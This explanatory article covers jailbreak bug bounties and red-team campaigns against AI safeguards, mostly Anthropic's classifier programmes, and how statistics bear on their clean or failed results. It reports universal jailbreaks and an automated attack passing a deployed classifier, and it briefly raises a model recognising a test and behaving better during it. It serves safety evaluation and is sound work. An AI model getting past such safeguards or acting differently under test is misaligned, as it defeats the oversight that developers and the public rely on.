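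## Cases collected under a plan: bounties, red-team campaigns and clean results

Public reports leave out most failed attacks, and a developer cannot tell from its logs which attacks its safeguards missed. Testers can avoid much of this problem by deciding beforehand what to count and recording every attempt. Companies do this with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they find, and with red-team campaigns, which recruit people to attack a system for some period. A successful attack in either is the same kind of case as a published jailbreak, but readers can know much more about how it came about.

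### What a plan adds

A good plan supplies a count of attempts, a fixed definition of success, a comparator (as in a replay test) and a stopping rule.

A bounty does not by itself show how many attempts failed, because it pays only for successes. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic opened a bounty for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities. According to El lado del mal's *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), the company grades each report, partly by whether the technique works for one request, one type of request or everything. The grades make the reports comparable. To learn how hard the jailbreaks were to find, Anthropic would also have to count the failed attempts in its logs.

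Defining success in advance keeps testers from deciding afterwards what counts. The definition also has to name the judge, because the choice of judge affects the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found this again when it compared six judges. Timm and colleagues also had people check their automated judge, which had missed 21 of 85 real successes against Gemini 3.1 Pro and counted 4 of 87 failures as successes.

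A stopping rule matters because a developer who can stop at any time can stop after a lucky run. Suppose a safeguard fails in 1 percent of attempts, and the developer wants to announce 300 attempts without a failure. A single run of 300 has about a 5 percent chance of being clean. But if the developer starts counting again after each failure, a clean run of 300 will come along after about 1,940 attempts on average. The announcement would be true, and it would leave out about 19 failures. (Starting again is reasonable if the developer has repaired the safeguard in the meantime, but the earlier failures still belong in the report.)

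Developers have to choose all these details themselves. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that there is no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming, and repeats the concern that some of it is done more for show than to reduce risk.

### Anthropic's first programme

The red-team programme that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025 is unusually well documented. They received 800 applications through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and invited 405 people. Participants tried to get a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 participants were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total.

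The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on this (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417), or about 26 hours per active participant. The estimate comes from usage logs that they calibrated against participants' own reports, so it may be too high.

To define success, the researchers collected answers from a model without safeguards and listed the key information in them. A language model then graded each participant's answers against the list. An answer passed if it scored at least half the unguarded model's average score. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and, for most of the programme, could resubmit once. This made the test harder for the classifiers, because a real novice would not know which answers were good.

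Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six questions at the half-detail threshold. When answers had to match the unguarded model's detail, no single report contained more than five. (The best result, six, combines all of one participant's reports.) Over 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question at the half-detail threshold, but only four contained an answer to the hardest. The programme might well have ended differently if all ten questions had been like the easiest one.

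One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. The researchers traced it to a software error that let a little text through after a classifier had flagged the answer, and they did not count it. Excluding it is right for judging the classifier but not for judging the whole system. A plan can state in advance which of the two it tests.

Participants who submitted the highest-scoring reports mostly exploited how the grader awarded points, and the researchers believe the scores greatly overstate how useful many of these answers were. If so, the classifiers worked better than the scores suggest.

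### What the classifiers contributed

Sharma and colleagues also ran a random sample of the participants' prompts against versions of the system with different safeguards:

| Version of the system | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no classifiers | About 16% |
| Refusal training only | About 14% |
| Refusal training and a classifier on requests | 2% |
| Refusal training and classifiers on requests and answers | 0.5% |

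The two classifiers together cut the success rate by a factor of about 28. But about 84 percent of the prompts failed even against a model with no safeguards, so those failures can't be credited to the classifiers. The researchers think so many failed because participants changed the meaning of the questions while trying to get past the safeguards. The participants wrote their prompts for a model that already had refusal training, so the fact that this training appears almost useless in the table is little evidence of how it handles plain requests.

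The most serious limitation is that the tested system refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, too much for a product anyone could sell. The researchers then built a version with far fewer false alarms, and it did well on the same prompts, but the participants never got to attack it. The researchers also note that participants were paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail an unguarded model would give, so they had little reason to look for stronger attacks. The programme also tested only a chatbot with preset questions.

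In February 2025 Anthropic held a public challenge with eight levels. According to The Decoder (2025), Jan Leike of Anthropic said on 9 February that someone had passed all eight after an estimated 3,700 hours of collective effort, though not with a universal jailbreak, which someone found later. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One team passed every level with a universal jailbreak, another with a "borderline-universal" one, and two with several separate jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* also reports one universal jailbreak against the first-generation classifiers.

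That one case refutes the claim that the system in the challenge had no universal jailbreak. It is consistent with the earlier programme's result, which was only that about 183 people had looked for one and not found it.

### Four systems compared

Anthropic raised the maximum reward to $25,000 for its next programme, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. In January 2026 a follow-up paper compared four generations of classifiers. For this comparison, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that answered more than five of eight questions with at least half the unguarded detail:

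| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two-stage | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production-grade | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

The exchange classifier reads each answer together with the request that led to it. The later systems save computing power by putting a classifier that needs little of it in front of one that needs more. The production-grade system refused only 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic over a month, so its result applies to a system a company could deploy, unlike the result for the 2025 prototype.

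People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the production-grade system, and nobody found a universal jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Participants had found four such jailbreaks in the last-generation system, after an average of 27 hours by their own account, and one in the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Because the same method had already found universal jailbreaks in other systems, the later clean result is more credible.

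The numbers are still too small to show that the newest system is stronger. It received 22 percent of the 893,000 queries sent to the two systems, so if it were exactly as strong as the last generation, each of the 14 vulnerabilities would have had a 22 percent chance of turning up there. In that case, there would be about a 15 percent chance of finding at most one vulnerability in the newest system, and about a 37 percent chance of finding all four universal jailbreaks in the older one. The evidence is weaker still if one participant found several of the 13 vulnerabilities. Cunningham and colleagues have other support for the new design, since its combination of classifiers also did best on a fixed set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming.

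The researchers also changed the rules between campaigns. For the last two systems, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that answered fewer questions. The sample questions and criteria probably made attacks easier to find, but the lower payments may have discouraged people from submitting an attack that answered six of the eight questions. The systems also guarded different Claude models, although the researchers doubt that this made much difference. The comparison would have been cleaner if they had assigned the same participants at random to the old and new systems, under the same rules.

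### From red-team hours to a claim about risk

None of these figures shows how many people a safeguard would stop from causing harm. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to estimate that number. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose model could help novices cause large-scale harm if it had no safeguards.

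The developer starts by asking experts to write a representative set of harmful requests. Red teamers try to get answers to them, and the developer plots how many requests each person has fulfilled against the time that person has spent getting past the safeguards. From these curves the developer estimates E(r), the time an attacker needs to get r requests past the safeguards. If a novice without that obstacle would make Q requests a day, then

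chance of success after r ÷ Q + E(r) days with safeguards = chance of success after r ÷ Q days without them

In this model, the safeguards make the same progress take longer without making the answers worse, and some people give up. The developer therefore also needs experts to estimate how many people try each year, how long they would persist, and how often they would succeed without AI.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 novices a year make an attempt, and that anyone who gets answers to 60 requests has a 10 percent chance of causing the harm. At two requests a day, getting those answers takes 30 days without safeguards. If red-team results suggest that evading the safeguards adds 60 days, it takes 90 days with them. If 40 of the 100 novices would persist for 30 days but only 5 for 90, the expected number of successes is 4 a year without safeguards and 0.5 with them. If 0.2 a year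 would happen without any AI, the guarded model adds 0.3. The developer multiplies this increase by the expected damage per success and compares the result with a limit set beforehand.

The answer depends heavily on the experts' estimates. If 20 people would persist for 90 days instead of 5, the guarded model adds 1.8 successes a year, six times as many, even though the red-team results are the same. Clymer and colleagues call their quantitative model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They recommend cautious estimates, but warn that too much caution causes false alarms and burdens companies. The main benefit of the quantitative model may be that critics can see which estimate they disagree with.

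Account bans need a separate evaluation. If the developer kept banning its red teamers, they would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and the results would vary more. In the main evaluation, the developer therefore tells red teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty for each ban. A second red team estimates the penalty by trying to open new accounts despite identity checks. If replacing an account takes 8 hours, a red teamer who spends 10 hours on evasion and would have been banned three times has a total of 34 hours. Experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that red teamers cannot try, such as using a stolen identity.

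This method makes it somewhat easier to judge a ban's effect, because nobody has to guess what a particular user would have done without the ban. But it counts only the time a ban costs the user. Some people would presumably stop after a ban, particularly if they feared a report to the police, and the method would then understate how much bans help. Clymer and colleagues accept errors in that direction because they aim to avoid underestimating the risk.

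The red team keeps working after release and may use anything an attacker could find online, including published jailbreaks. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak that takes minutes to copy, E(r) drops from 60 days to almost nothing, and the expected number of successes in the example rises back towards 4 a year. The imaginary developer promises to respond within a month. In a simulation with example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough, but it would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days.

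### What no failures in 520 attempts rules out

Many tests end with no failures at all. A simple rule from medical statistics, the rule of three, gives the highest failure rate that remains plausible after such a clean result. If none of n independent attempts fails, the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, is about 3 ÷ n. This is the rate at which a clean result would occur only 5 percent of the time:

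(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. No failures in 520 attempts gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.57 percent, or one in 174. At that limit, a safeguard that faces 100,000 similar attacks would fail about 570 times. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show that. A safeguard that fails once in 1,000 attempts would still have a 59 percent chance of stopping all 520.

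The rule assumes independent attempts, but test sets often contain many versions of the same few requests. If requests come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, a standard correction divides the number of attempts by 1.9. The 520 requests then carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the limit roughly doubles to 1.1 percent. Kaur treats this correction as an approximation.

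Reports also need a clear definition of an attempt. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which 4 of 328 prompts led to a response that counted as harmful. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not report how many were harmful. Readers can calculate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which matters more to users.

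### When a clean result outweighs a failure

A clean result can also be evidence for one failure rate over another. Kaur compares a given rate p with half that rate, since developers often claim to have halved their failures. The likelihood ratio of a clean result, in favour of the lower rate, is

[(1 − p ÷ 2) ÷ (1 − p)]ⁿ

For 520 attempts, Kaur's figures, converted here from bits to likelihood ratios, are as follows:

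| Rates compared | A clean result favours | Exactly one failure favours |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | The lower rate, by 13.7 | The lower rate, by 6.8 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | The lower rate, by 3.7 | The lower rate, by 1.8 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | The lower rate, by 1.3 | The higher rate, by 1.5 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | The lower rate, by 1.03 | The higher rate, by 1.95 |

Surprisingly, the single failure in the first row favours the safer hypothesis. On average, 520 attempts would produce 5.2 failures at a rate of 1 percent and 2.6 at 0.5 percent. One failure is fewer than either rate predicts, but it is closer to the lower prediction. It would take four failures to favour the higher rate, and then only slightly. A newspaper that reported the one failure as proof of a weak safeguard would therefore be wrong.

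A clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence at a rate of about 0.00133, or one in 750, which Kaur calls the crossing rate. For a comparison with half the rate, it is approximately the natural logarithm of 2 divided by the number of attempts, here 520. Above the crossing rate, a clean result is the stronger evidence because failures should be common and their absence is surprising. Below it, a failure is unlikely in 520 attempts, so a clean result is weak evidence and a failure is stronger.

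These comparisons require a count of attempts, which jailbreaks posted on social media rarely include. They also concern only the failure rate, not whether a model can produce the harmful output at all. Kaur considers a reproduced failure strong evidence that it can, and a clean result almost no evidence that it can't.

The required number of attempts grows quickly as failures become rarer. These are Kaur's figures for a clean result, again comparing each rate with half of it:

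| Strength of evidence for the lower rate | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Likelihood ratio of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Likelihood ratio of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The amount of evidence a regulator needs depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. A regulator that starts with even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs a likelihood ratio of 100. AdvBench is too small to reach that ratio, even at a rate of 1 percent. Kaur takes 100,000 attempts as a practical maximum, which is too few to reach even a ratio of 2 at a rate of 0.001 percent. In such cases, Kaur recommends that developers stop enlarging the test and rely on other kinds of evidence.

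Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint, and Kaur assumed the failure rates in it because developers have published few measurements. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and easy to check. Deciding which column of the table applies to a real safeguard is harder, and for the most dangerous requests nobody seems to know. Developers can therefore use the table to find how large a test they would need for a given failure rate, but not to judge whether their existing tests were large enough.

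### Why a campaign counts as one trial

Red teamers usually send a request, study the response and adjust the next attempt, rather than working through a fixed list. Kaur argues that an expert who sends 100 requests this way has run one trial, not 100, because each request depends on the ones before it. For a second trial, another person would have to start from the beginning without knowing what the first person had learned.

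In the Anthropic results, Cunningham and colleagues divide the number of vulnerabilities by the number of queries. This is a fair way to adjust for effort, but 198,000 queries from people who each refined their own attacks are not 198,000 independent trials. The first programme is easier to count by campaign, because Sharma and colleagues give the number of active participants. If about 183 people worked independently and none found a universal jailbreak, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1.6 percent on the share of similar people who would find one, so as many as 160 of 10,000 such attackers might succeed. The public challenge, where one team among 339 participants found a universal jailbreak, is consistent with that limit.

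Campaigns can make up for their small number by being better at telling strong safeguards from weak ones. Suppose a team can break 90 percent of weak safeguards and 10 percent of strong ones. The team is then nine times as likely to fail against a strong safeguard as against a weak one (0.90 ÷ 0.10). A fixed list of requests would need about 4,400 clean attempts to provide equally strong evidence that a safeguard's failure rate is 0.05 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

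If the team instead breaks 90 percent of weak safeguards and 90 percent of strong ones, it fails 10 percent of the time either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a failure is no evidence of which kind of safeguard it faced. If it breaks 90 percent of weak safeguards and 85 percent of strong ones, five independent failures in a row give a ratio of about 7.6, still less than the ratio from one failure by the first team. These percentages are illustrative and do not come from real campaigns. A high attack success rate is therefore not a sign of a good test, and there are separate doubts about whether such rates are valid measurements.

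A developer can estimate how often a red team breaks weak safeguards by including a known weak one among the systems the team attacks, without saying which it is. Kaur calls for this kind of positive control and says almost no laboratory reports the result. It is harder to estimate how often the team breaks strong safeguards, because the developer first needs a safeguard that it has reason to consider strong without relying on the team's results. The comparison could also be unreliable if a model recognises the test and behaves better during it.

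### Failures the testers did not find

Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that finding no risks does not mean the risks are low. They point to earlier work in which flaws often went undetected, especially when red teams had limited access or resources, and to doubts about whether red-teaming results are reproducible. The results can depend on the team's members, their instructions, the number of rounds and the tools the model can use. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also notes that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities and that red teaming is particularly difficult where several AI agents interact.

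The limit of 0.57 percent applies only to attempts like the 520 in the test. If real attackers use a method unlike any of those, it could succeed every time without affecting the test result, and no calculation from the number of attempts can account for that. Kaur compared two common test sets with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the test requests resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the test sets with.

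In the bounty for Anthropic's two-stage classifier system, no jailbreak got the model to answer every question in as much detail as an unguarded model would. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for that system, with substantial effort and automated tools. In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues reported that one automated attack got between 92 and 100 percent of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's latest deployed classifier, depending on the model, with little loss of accuracy.

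The bounty results were still accurate for the participants and the methods they used. A company worried about lone novices could reasonably give the results a lot of weight, at least until someone publishes a tool that novices can use. The bounties were the wrong test for well-funded attackers, and another thousand hours with the same kind of participants would not have changed that.
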